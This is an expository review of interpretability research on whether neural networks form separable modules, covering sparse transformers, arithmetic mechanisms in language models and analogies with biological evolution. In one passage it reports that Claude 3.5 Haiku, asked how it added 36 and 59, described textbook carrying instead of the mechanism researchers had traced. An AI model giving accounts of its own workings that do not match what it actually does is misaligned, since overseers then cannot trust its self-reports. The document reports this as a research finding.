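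In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few channels of the residual stream, so it can't spread a concept over many of them.

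The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss while everything outside it stayed at its average activity. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit decides whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works like this:

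1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model produce too few closing brackets. The full model did make this mistake, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

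But a network with few connections doesn't necessarily divide into separate groups. If everyone in a city knew only four other people, chosen at random, their acquaintances would still form one web with no natural divisions. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues showed that each circuit is sufficient for its task and that deleting it severely harms performance on that task. To establish functional modularity, they would also have to show that deleting a circuit doesn't harm other abilities. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't, and in more complex tasks concepts are still spread over nodes that also have other functions.

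*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. It also notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an interpretable weight need not belong to just one module.

### The price of sparsity

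Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. If the model grows while the number of surviving weights stays the same, both its predictions and its circuits improve, because training has more places to put each connection. But OpenAI had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

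The extra compute that sparse models need probably partly reflects how much an ordinary model relies on its tangled connections, since a dense model can use every connection for several purposes. Some of it is also due to engineering, because current hardware and software handle dense tables of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones, and the training method leaves many neurons dead. Gao and colleagues expect considerable improvements, but they doubt that sparse models of this kind will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

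Researchers had to impose sparsity to get such small circuits, which is evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce them by default, at least when circuits are counted in neurons and channels. Ordinary models could still have orderly mechanisms in other units, such as Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces of weight tables, which can each span many neurons. A dense model might also be a compressed version of a larger, sparse one, roughly as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Sparse training would then reveal mechanisms that dense models also have. Alternatively, the sparsity constraint might force a model to learn different mechanisms.

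To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them at every stage. They kept the dense model fixed and trained the sparse model and the bridges so that either model could continue a computation begun in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

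These edits show that the sparse model's channels can help locate information in the dense model. They are weaker evidence that both models process that information through the same connections, because the bridges were trained to make one model's activity usable by the other.

The bracket mistake is a more independent comparison. Dense models of similar ability also made it on long lists, so a weakness predicted from a circuit in a sparse model also appeared in ordinary ones. The dense models may average a signal for brackets in the same way. But all attention heads take weighted averages over earlier text, so long lists could also dilute the signal in a quite different circuit.

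## Whether each ability has one mechanism or many

A language model may need to add in many settings, including plain sums, dates, prices and scientific tables. It might reuse one mechanism for all of them, or it might have a patchwork of partial mechanisms that cover different cases. Networks don't always reuse mechanisms. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to compute two sums, and the networks learned addition separately for each. An explanation of how a model adds in one setting applies to the others only if the model uses the same mechanism there.

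### Telling reuse from patchwork

Suppose researchers have found the neurons that a model uses for plain sums, and want to know whether it also uses them to answer "What month is six months after August?" Three experiments can help:

| Experiment | Result if the model reuses addition | Result if it has a patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the neurons for plain sums | Month questions fail too | Month questions survive |
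| Copy activity from "6 + 8 =" into a month question | The answer becomes February, the month that 14 stands for | The answer doesn't follow the sum |
| Copy activity from the month question into a plain sum | The answer becomes 14 | The answer doesn't follow the month question |

Ablation is the least conclusive of these tests. Removing the neurons might break both tasks because the neurons help to read numbers, not because they add them, and backups might hide a real dependence. Copying from the sum to the month question shows that the later layers can turn a number into a month, but they might not normally do so. Copying in the other direction is more informative, because 14 can appear only if the model had already computed it for the month question.

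A model can also share one step of a calculation and keep others separate, so researchers have to ask about each step.

### A bag of heuristics

Much of the evidence for patchwork comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including Llama 3 8B, on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token. To find the important components, the team replaced each component's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

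The arithmetic circuit found in Llama 3 8B was 96 per cent faithful. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers were enough for high faithfulness.

Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. For example, one was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules concerned a single input, such as whether the first number was even. The team counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covered. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron adds a little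 to the right answer's score, and together these additions make that score the highest.

Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. More rules applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. On the prompts it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support.

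A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is a patch, because it doesn't help with other results. But many simple rules can together form a general method. For example, a whole number between 150 and 159 that ends in 8 must be 158. Rules for 100 such ranges and ten last digits would be enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 999. Finding that neurons follow simple rules therefore doesn't settle whether the model has a patchwork, because that also depends on how the rules combine.

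Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes addition as a single algorithm in three models, nearly the same ones that Nikankin and colleagues studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models place numbers on a helix, a curve that circles round as it moves forward. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix with the Clock method, which Zhong and colleagues had described in small networks. Nikankin and colleagues regard such wave-like features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

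Their own account has limits too. They chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people could recognise, and they acknowledge that models processing numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### One sum, two paths

Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how partial mechanisms can work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum 36 + 59 through two parallel paths:

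1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
4. Together the two paths favour 95. The numbers 85 and 105 also end in 5, but they are further from 92.

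Both paths contribute to the same sum, and each supplies information that the other lacks. This is a sensible division of labour rather than a patchwork, in which one path might handle sums below 50 and the other the rest.

However, each path contains features that work only for particular pairs of digits. The feature for 6 and 9 doesn't help with adding 7 and 9, so the model needs other features for other pairs. A table covering every pair would have 55 entries if order doesn't matter, and it would give the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. So the model may have one general method at the level of paths and a set of special cases at the level of features.

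When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identifies the state, as the model that Arora and colleagues studied did, but it also uses a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin more directly. Both routes lead to the full answer, and neither handles a separate set of cases. An explanation that included only one would still be incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in a replacement model, which uses interpretable features in place of MLP neurons, and then checked their main claims by changing activity in the original model. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the mechanisms in their published examples may be tidier than those in the rest of the model.

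### The same addition in other settings

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of reuse, because the feature affects the predicted year as we would expect from its role in plain sums.

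In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested reuse more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B, using plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this rather than move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months in one.

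The addition relies heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total. Ablating them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. By the same criterion, 16 neurons were important for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

Copying activity from a plain sum into a month question made the model answer with the month that matched the sum, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying activity the other way made it complete the sum with the number it had worked out for the month, or with that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases.

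The 28 neurons also show how rules can combine into a general method. They form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The group for cycles of 5 can distinguish 14 from 13 but not from 19, because 14 and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by 5. Other groups distinguish such pairs. One neuron in the group for cycles of 5 responds partly to whether the number being added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron is part of a calculation that serves every task the team tested, although on its own it looks like an isolated heuristic.

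This weakens the case for patchwork without refuting it. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and mainly one of its layers, with numbers up to 100 in the plain sums, whereas Nikankin and colleagues looked at 16 layers and numbers up to 1,000. Some of the heuristics may not belong to any larger system. Feucht and colleagues also compared subjects and found that one operation serves several of them, while Nikankin and colleagues compared operations and found that roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three.

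Different operations can share parts of a network if training encourages it. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) started training from a small model that could already add, and some of its addition features came to be used for subtraction too.

### Shared features across languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the circuits overlapped but were not identical.

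The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. This suggests that the model chooses the relation between words separately from the language of the answer. But the substitution needed about four to six times the normal activity, so it is weaker evidence about how much these features do at their usual strength.

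Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. The shared features often had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Languages therefore share some steps but not others, much as month calculations and plain sums share the addition but not the conversion of the result into a month.

### Counting characters in a line

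Some documents limit the width of each line, so a model that predicts their text must also predict the line breaks. It must count the characters since the last break, work out the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Counting characters is hard because tokens vary in length and aren't labelled with their number of characters. A model could do this task with a patchwork of separate rules, one for each width.

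*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more orderly mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represents the character count as a position along a winding curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinct, and a separate dimension for each count, which would use too many dimensions.

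The model represents line widths along a similar curve. An attention head in effect rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Because the rotation applies to the whole curve, the same head works for any width. One head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

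The same mechanism looks much more fragmented when it is described with a dictionary of features. The researchers first found ten features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. These features are overlapping sections of one curve, but on their own they could be mistaken for ten separate counters. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of such needlessly complicated explanations a "complexity tax". Some abilities may therefore look like a patchwork of mechanisms because of the tools researchers use.

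Even here, the model reused the mechanism only partially. It seems to measure the width of earlier lines by counting characters in a similar way, but with a partly different set of heads.

### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

Erratic performance is the most familiar evidence that a single ability can rely on many mechanisms. In the early 2020s, GPT-3's accuracy at counting could depend on which objects it was counting. This would make sense if the model had learned to count different things separately.

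In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, on 541 tasks whose requirements a program could check, such as a minimum word count. GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9 per cent of the original prompts. The team then wrote nine variants of each prompt and counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded on all ten versions. The pass rate fell to 78.4 per cent.

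The fall reflects more than harmless rewording, since only three of the nine variants merely reworded the prompt. Three added another requirement, and three changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". On the original and the three rewordings alone, GPT-5 passed 90.4 per cent of tasks.

Some fall is also inevitable when a model has to succeed several times in a row. If every version were as hard as the original and failures were independent, the expected pass rates would be

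four versions: 0.959⁴ ≈ 85 per cent

ten versions: 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent

GPT-5 did better than this in both cases, so its failures tended to cluster on the same tasks. Small changes in a prompt sometimes mattered, but the headline figure makes their effect look larger than it was.

Even a large effect of wording wouldn't establish patchwork, because a shared mechanism can also produce uneven results. For example, Llama 3.1 8B often gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the model's activity on month questions it had answered wrongly and copied it into plain sums. The correct total, which is 30 (10 + 20) for the October question, appeared in 63 per cent of cases. The shared addition had often worked, and the error came from converting the total into a month.

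Reuse can even cause errors. Some of the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to measure lines also respond to "@@", which marks sections in records of changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the model became much worse at predicting the line break. The errors came from heads that had learned a cue from another setting, but someone who saw only the outputs might think the model had many separate mechanisms and none that covered this case.

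Consistent success on a test also doesn't show whether a model uses one mechanism or many, since a patchwork of enough mechanisms can answer every question. The model's own explanations don't settle this either. When Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain how it had added 36 and 59, it generated a description of the textbook method of carrying the one, not the two paths they had traced.

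### Freeborn's case for patchwork as the default

The philosopher David Freeborn argues that we should normally expect a patchwork. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) had accepted that these systems often understand what they model, but called that understanding "fractured". In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) explains this fracturing with three premises: availability, discoverability and stability.

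Availability means that a large network can fit its training data with a patchwork that treats different cases separately. Networks can memorise images with completely random labels, where there is no general rule to find. Freeborn also points out that plain ReLU networks build curved surfaces from many flat pieces. The random-label evidence is convincing, but it shows only that patchworks are possible. The flat pieces are less relevant, because every plain ReLU network has them, whether or not its neurons follow a common rule.

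Gradient descent tends to discover patchworks first, because its steps are small and fitting a few cases at a time is easier than finding what all the cases have in common. Shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it, fit this pattern, as does the memorising that precedes grokking. Nikankin and colleagues followed a language model through training and found that heuristics were already the main source of its correct answers at the earliest stage they examined. But this order isn't universal. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on simple targets, and the networks did well on new inputs as soon as they had fitted the training examples.

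Stability means that a patchwork tends to persist once it predicts the training data well, because the loss no longer pushes the network to reorganise. Freeborn's main example is the small networks that grokked modular addition. He holds that they would have gone on memorising indefinitely without weight decay, but this is too strong, since Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite earlier studies in which networks grokked without it. Their own experiments support a weaker version of the premise. When they rewarded a small transformer for having regular patterns of activity, it grokked modular division in less than a tenth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone.

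The stability premise is also harder to apply to language models. Nobody can predict every next word, so the loss never reaches zero and improvements can still lower it. A mechanism that helps with sums, dates and references could lower the loss on all three. Reuse isn't guaranteed, but training won't necessarily stop at an adequate patchwork of separate mechanisms.

Freeborn concludes from the three premises that a network will usually develop a unified mechanism only if something keeps pushing it towards simpler solutions and the subject contains a simple regularity that the network can represent. How the network receives its inputs may also matter. Freeborn presents this as a tendency rather than a law, and accepts that local pieces can capture real structure if they are well organised.

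That qualification matters for Freeborn's main example of patchwork, the arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. Freeborn attributes these heuristics partly to language models breaking numbers into fragments, but every number in those experiments was a single token. In a closely related model, Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with simple rules worked together as a reusable adder. Arithmetic in language models therefore contrasts with modular addition much less clearly than the argument requires.

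### Whether more training data produces unity

Another proposal is that models develop unified mechanisms for subjects their training data covers well, and fragmented ones where examples are scarce. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training tends to split concepts into disconnected pieces, and they expect this splitting to be worse where data is sparse.

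The idea is plausible because memorising a million sums is much harder than memorising ten, so a general rule becomes more useful as the number of examples grows. Broad coverage in the training data could therefore provide some of the pressure towards simplicity that Freeborn considers necessary. Line breaks fit this account, since they are common in training text and the mechanism that handles them is unusually orderly.

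Good coverage in the training data doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism, however. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained had plenty of examples of both sums, yet they didn't reuse one adder. Scarce examples don't always lead to separate mechanisms, either. Makou and colleagues found that language models copied rare and common words with largely the same mechanism.

How often a type of question appears in training text may affect some steps of a model's computation more than others. For example, text probably contains far fewer questions asking which month is twenty months after October than questions asking which is two months after June. Llama 3.1 8B uses its ordinary addition for both, but it often fails to convert a large total into a month, and seems to lack a reliable mechanism for that step.

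None of these studies varied coverage while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do so by training the same model several times on text that differs only in how often questions about months appear, then copying activity between those questions and plain sums in each version. If coverage is decisive, copying should fail in the versions that saw few month questions and work in those that saw many. On Freeborn's account, extra examples should make little difference unless they also make a patchwork harder to sustain.

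## How evolution builds on existing structure and how gradient descent differs

Freeborn expects a network to keep a patchwork once it works well enough, and biologists have long said something similar about organisms. The geneticist François Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, described living things as patchworks that natural selection pieces together from whatever is available. Other researchers take organs, cells and reusable proteins as signs that long optimisation produces separable parts, and they expect the same of trained networks. Both analogies hold only as far as gradient descent works like natural selection.

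### Making do with existing parts

Jacob compares natural selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer because it can only modify organisms that already exist. An engineer plans a product in advance and gets materials and tools that suit it. A tinkerer has no plan and makes something workable out of odds and ends, such as a radio cabinet from a broken chair.

Jacob's example is the lung. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger surface there did better, so pouches formed and slowly grew into lungs. Every generation of fish had to keep eating and breathing while the oesophagus changed, whereas an engineer could have taken it out of service to rebuild it.

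This way of building tends to leave functions entangled. Blood clotting, inflammation and one branch of the immune system each depend on a chain of about ten proteins, in which the first protein cuts the second, a product of that reaction cuts the third, and so on. A fragment from one chain can also act in another chain or in a completely different process, so removing a protein to prevent clotting might also disturb the body's defences. Many genes affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. For example, faults in a single human gene cause phenylketonuria, which can damage the brain if untreated and can also lighten the skin and hair.

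But building on existing parts also favours parts that can change independently. A mutation that improves a protein for a new job may spoil it for the old one. If the organism has a second copy of the gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Jacob reports the common hypothesis that many new proteins arose this way, and suggests that a large fraction of a complex organism's genes may descend from a few ancestral genes.

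Tinkering therefore gives reasons to expect both entangled and modular structure. Reuse ties old and new functions together, but lineages whose parts can change independently should adapt faster. This capacity to adapt quickly, which biologists call evolvability, benefits lineages only in the long run, so natural selection may be too weak to favour modularity for that reason alone.

### Two watchmakers

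The economist Herbert Simon made the best-known argument for separable parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers often phone them while they work. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

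Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. If p is that chance and an assembly has k parts, the average number of attempts at adding a part before the assembly is complete is

((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

For Tempus, k is 1,000, so the formula gives about 2.3 million attempts. Hora needs about 10.6 attempts for each assembly of ten. A watch takes 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the final one), so he needs about 1,174 attempts in total. Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to one, which Saltzer (1996) corrected to 1,973 to one in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*.

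With no telephone, Tempus would need 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110. Subassemblies save time only because unfinished work falls apart.

Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they can pass through stable intermediate forms, and that this is why nature contains so many systems made of parts within parts. He called many of these systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not negligible, between parts.

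His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature is uneven at first, it evens out within each room in a few hours but takes days to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature, which one thermometer per room is enough to track.

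Studying one part of a neural network at a time would be safe if networks were nearly decomposable in this way. The groups that Filan and colleagues found in small image classifiers were much less separate than that, because about half of a typical group's connection weight led outside the group.

### What makes simulated networks modular

Researchers often study evolution with simulations that randomly change a population of networks, copy the networks that perform best, and repeat. When the goal stays constant, this usually produces tangled networks. Even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that make it fitter but less modular, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007).

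Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved modular networks by repeatedly changing the goal. In one experiment, a network received an image of eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. After some generations the goal changed to reporting a pattern on either side, and later it changed back. The two goals combine the same subproblems in different ways. The networks evolved a separate group of neurons for each side when the goals alternated, but not when the goal stayed fixed.

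Separate groups make it easy to switch between these goals. Suppose each group outputs 1 if it detects a pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and a final neuron compares the sum of the two outputs with a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 gives "both sides" and a threshold of 0.5 gives "either side", so changing one number is enough. In a tangled network, the same switch could require many changes. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later analysed a model simple enough to solve with equations, which helps to explain why such goals produce modules quickly and can also speed up evolution.

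The effect may depend on details of the simulation. A group of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the experiment with neural networks, using a somewhat different selection procedure, and got tangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating goals didn't increase modularity in its model for any combination of parameters. One possible reason is that when the same goals keep alternating, a network can evolve a tangled solution that happens to suit that particular switch.

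Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same eight-pixel task but kept the goal fixed and added a penalty for connections. They compared selection for accuracy alone with selection that sometimes also favoured networks whose connections were shorter in total. They ran each version 50 times, for 25,000 generations. They then counted how many generations networks that had reached perfect accuracy needed to adapt to a new goal.

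| Median result, except where marked | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Perfectly accurate networks existed at many levels of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone didn't favour the modular ones. It is harder to tell why networks that evolved with a penalty adapted faster, because they also had fewer neurons and connections. Evolution therefore had fewer numbers to adjust, which may account for some of their advantage.

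The connection cost also increased modularity, though by less, on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together. Finding groups in a network is therefore weak evidence that its task divides into matching parts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also produce hierarchy, meaning modules within modules. Without a cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

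These networks evolved, however, and earlier results for networks that learn were mixed. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which a penalty on long connections made a learning network more modular, and a 2001 study that didn't find the effect with other learning algorithms.

### How modular organisms are

Evidence from real organisms provides only mixed support for these simulations. Parter and colleagues compared maps of the chemical reactions in bacterial cells, called metabolic networks. Bacteria from more varied habitats had more modular networks, as the theory of varying goals predicts.

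Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 species. The correlation between habitat variety and modularity was 0.31 with an old database of reactions and −0.03 with a newer version, which listed on average 59 per cent more chemicals for each species. Missing data probably produced the original pattern, though Takemoto notes that a better measure of habitat variety might still reveal an effect.

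Evolution can also miss a modular design that would work better. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, studied a network of 145 neurons that performed better with modular wiring. When the wiring evolved by small changes, every simulation got stuck in a non-modular design. Simulations that duplicated existing structure seemed able to reach modular designs, which fits the importance Jacob gives to copied genes.

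In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, the biologist Steven Frank (2024) argues that natural selection is often too weak to tidy up the small details of a circuit, especially in small populations, where chance has more influence on which organisms leave offspring. Frank therefore expects the molecular circuits in animal and plant cells to have broader and more random wiring than those in bacteria.

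A circuit can behave precisely even if its wiring is random, so precise behaviour is not evidence of orderly wiring. In one of Frank's examples, a network of 20 nodes with fixed, random connections receives a signal that fluctuates over time. A simple statistical model uses the state of the nodes to predict the signal a short time ahead. The predictions are good because activity circulating in the network preserves traces of earlier inputs.

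### Gradient descent step by step

Even if biologists agreed on how modular organisms are, their answer might not apply to trained networks, because gradient descent differs from natural selection at almost every step.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A living organism | Random weights in a fixed architecture |
| Changes at each step | Random mutations in some genes | Adjustments to all the weights at once |
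| Source of direction | Differences in how many offspring organisms leave | The measured effect of each weight on the error |
| Demands on intermediate stages | They must survive and reproduce | They need not be useful |
| New parts | Copied genes and new structures | Usually none, since the number of neurons stays fixed |
| Cost of a connection | Material, energy, space and delay | None, unless engineers add one |

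The watchmaker argument doesn't carry over directly, because a half-trained network keeps its weights between steps and doesn't have to do anything useful yet. Random batches and dropout disturb training, but they don't make it start over. In this respect gradient descent is like Tempus if he were never interrupted, since building subassemblies would then only add work.

Gradient descent also has much better information than evolution about what to change, because the gradient provides it separately for every weight. Simon illustrates the value of such information with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough, because the dials can be set one at a time. An organism's success depends on all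 its genes together, so evolution's information is a bit like learning only whether the safe has opened, although a partly improved organism can leave more offspring.

The gradient differs somewhat from the clicks because the best value for one weight usually depends on the others. It shows only which small change would help at the current weights, so the computer has to recalculate it after each step. Even so, this is enough to adjust millions of interdependent weights together. Separable parts might make training faster, but training can succeed without them.

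Connections are also free in ordinary training. The computer multiplies by every weight in a dense layer whether or not the weight is zero. Weight decay doesn't change this. In its common form, it penalises the square of each weight. Suppose four neurons carry the same signal and a later neuron needs that signal at strength 1:

one connection of strength 1: 1² = 1

four connections of strength 0.25: 4 × 0.25² = 0.25

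Here weight decay favours four connections over one, the opposite of a cost on the number of connections.

Whether changes multiply or add may also matter. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares the two kinds of mutation in simulations. Mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number lead to sparse networks, and to modular ones when the goal is modular, because a connection near zero tends to stay there. Mutations that add a random number don't have this effect. Gradient descent also adds to each weight, so it may not produce modularity in the same way.

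But the amounts that gradient descent adds to the weights are not random. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, u and v, its strength is multiplied by uv, so the gradient for u is proportional to v. When both weights are close to zero, both change slowly, much as they would under mutations that multiply the weights. The comparison with evolution therefore gives some reason to doubt that training produces modules by itself, but doesn't show that it can't.

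### How training resembles tinkering

After the first step, gradient descent also modifies existing structure. Cammarata's language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy" and came to respond to "do it yourself". This looks like a small case of tinkering, since an existing detector gradually came to serve related functions. The reuse of addition features for subtraction in Quirke and colleagues' small model looks like another. Later skills can build on earlier ones, although this isn't guaranteed.

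Gradient descent most resembles evolution in fine-tuning, where engineers train a pretrained model further for a particular purpose. Like evolution, fine-tuning starts from a working system, and it often changes how the model uses its abilities without rebuilding them. Shone and Dunlap found hazardous knowledge hidden in models trained to forget it, which is consistent with this.

Still, gradient descent can dismantle old structure more freely than evolution can. When a network groks modular addition, for instance, the memorised answers disappear once a general mechanism has formed. Fine-tuning can also destroy an ability that the new training examples don't exercise, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A lineage of fish that lost the use of its oesophagus while developing lungs would have died out, but a network that temporarily loses an ability continues training.

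On simple tasks, evolution and gradient descent might arrive at similar mechanisms anyway. Frank used gradient descent to train a circuit with 12 adjustable parameters to predict whether a fluctuating number would rise or fall next. The best strategy is to predict that the latest change will continue, which is right about 80 per cent of the time. The circuit's accuracy began at chance and came close to that limit after 25,000 rounds of training. One of its two memory states tracked the previous input and the other tracked the latest change.

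Frank then designed a biochemical circuit on the same principle. Two molecules respond to the same input, one faster than the other, and a third responds to the difference between them, which indicates whether the input has been rising or falling. Frank tuned the circuit on a computer. The design is a hypothesis that biologists could test by looking for such circuits in cells, and it is not evidence that evolution has produced them.

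### Whether a varied world produces modular networks

Some AI alignment researchers argue that we should expect modularity in both organisms and networks, because both adapt to a world that is itself modular. The argument has four steps:

1. Features of the world, such as temperature, terrain and the supply of food, vary partly independently of one another.
2. A system that has to cope with many combinations of these features can adapt more easily if a separate part handles each one.
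3. Training data also contain many combinations of the same underlying features.
4. Trained networks will therefore tend to have parts that correspond to features of the world, and people who know that world should be able to recognise them.

Biology has examples of separable parts. Researchers can make bacteria follow different chemicals by swapping their receptors, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. If the argument is right, modularity doesn't depend on the details of natural selection, and interpretability researchers have good reason to look for recognisable parts in neural networks.

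One objection is that the goal of ordinary training doesn't vary as it did in Kashtan and Alon's experiments. Each batch contains different examples, but they come from the same collection, so the objective stays the same on average. In the simulations, networks that evolved under a constant goal were tangled. Training that moves from one task to another would be closer to the simulations in which the goal varied.

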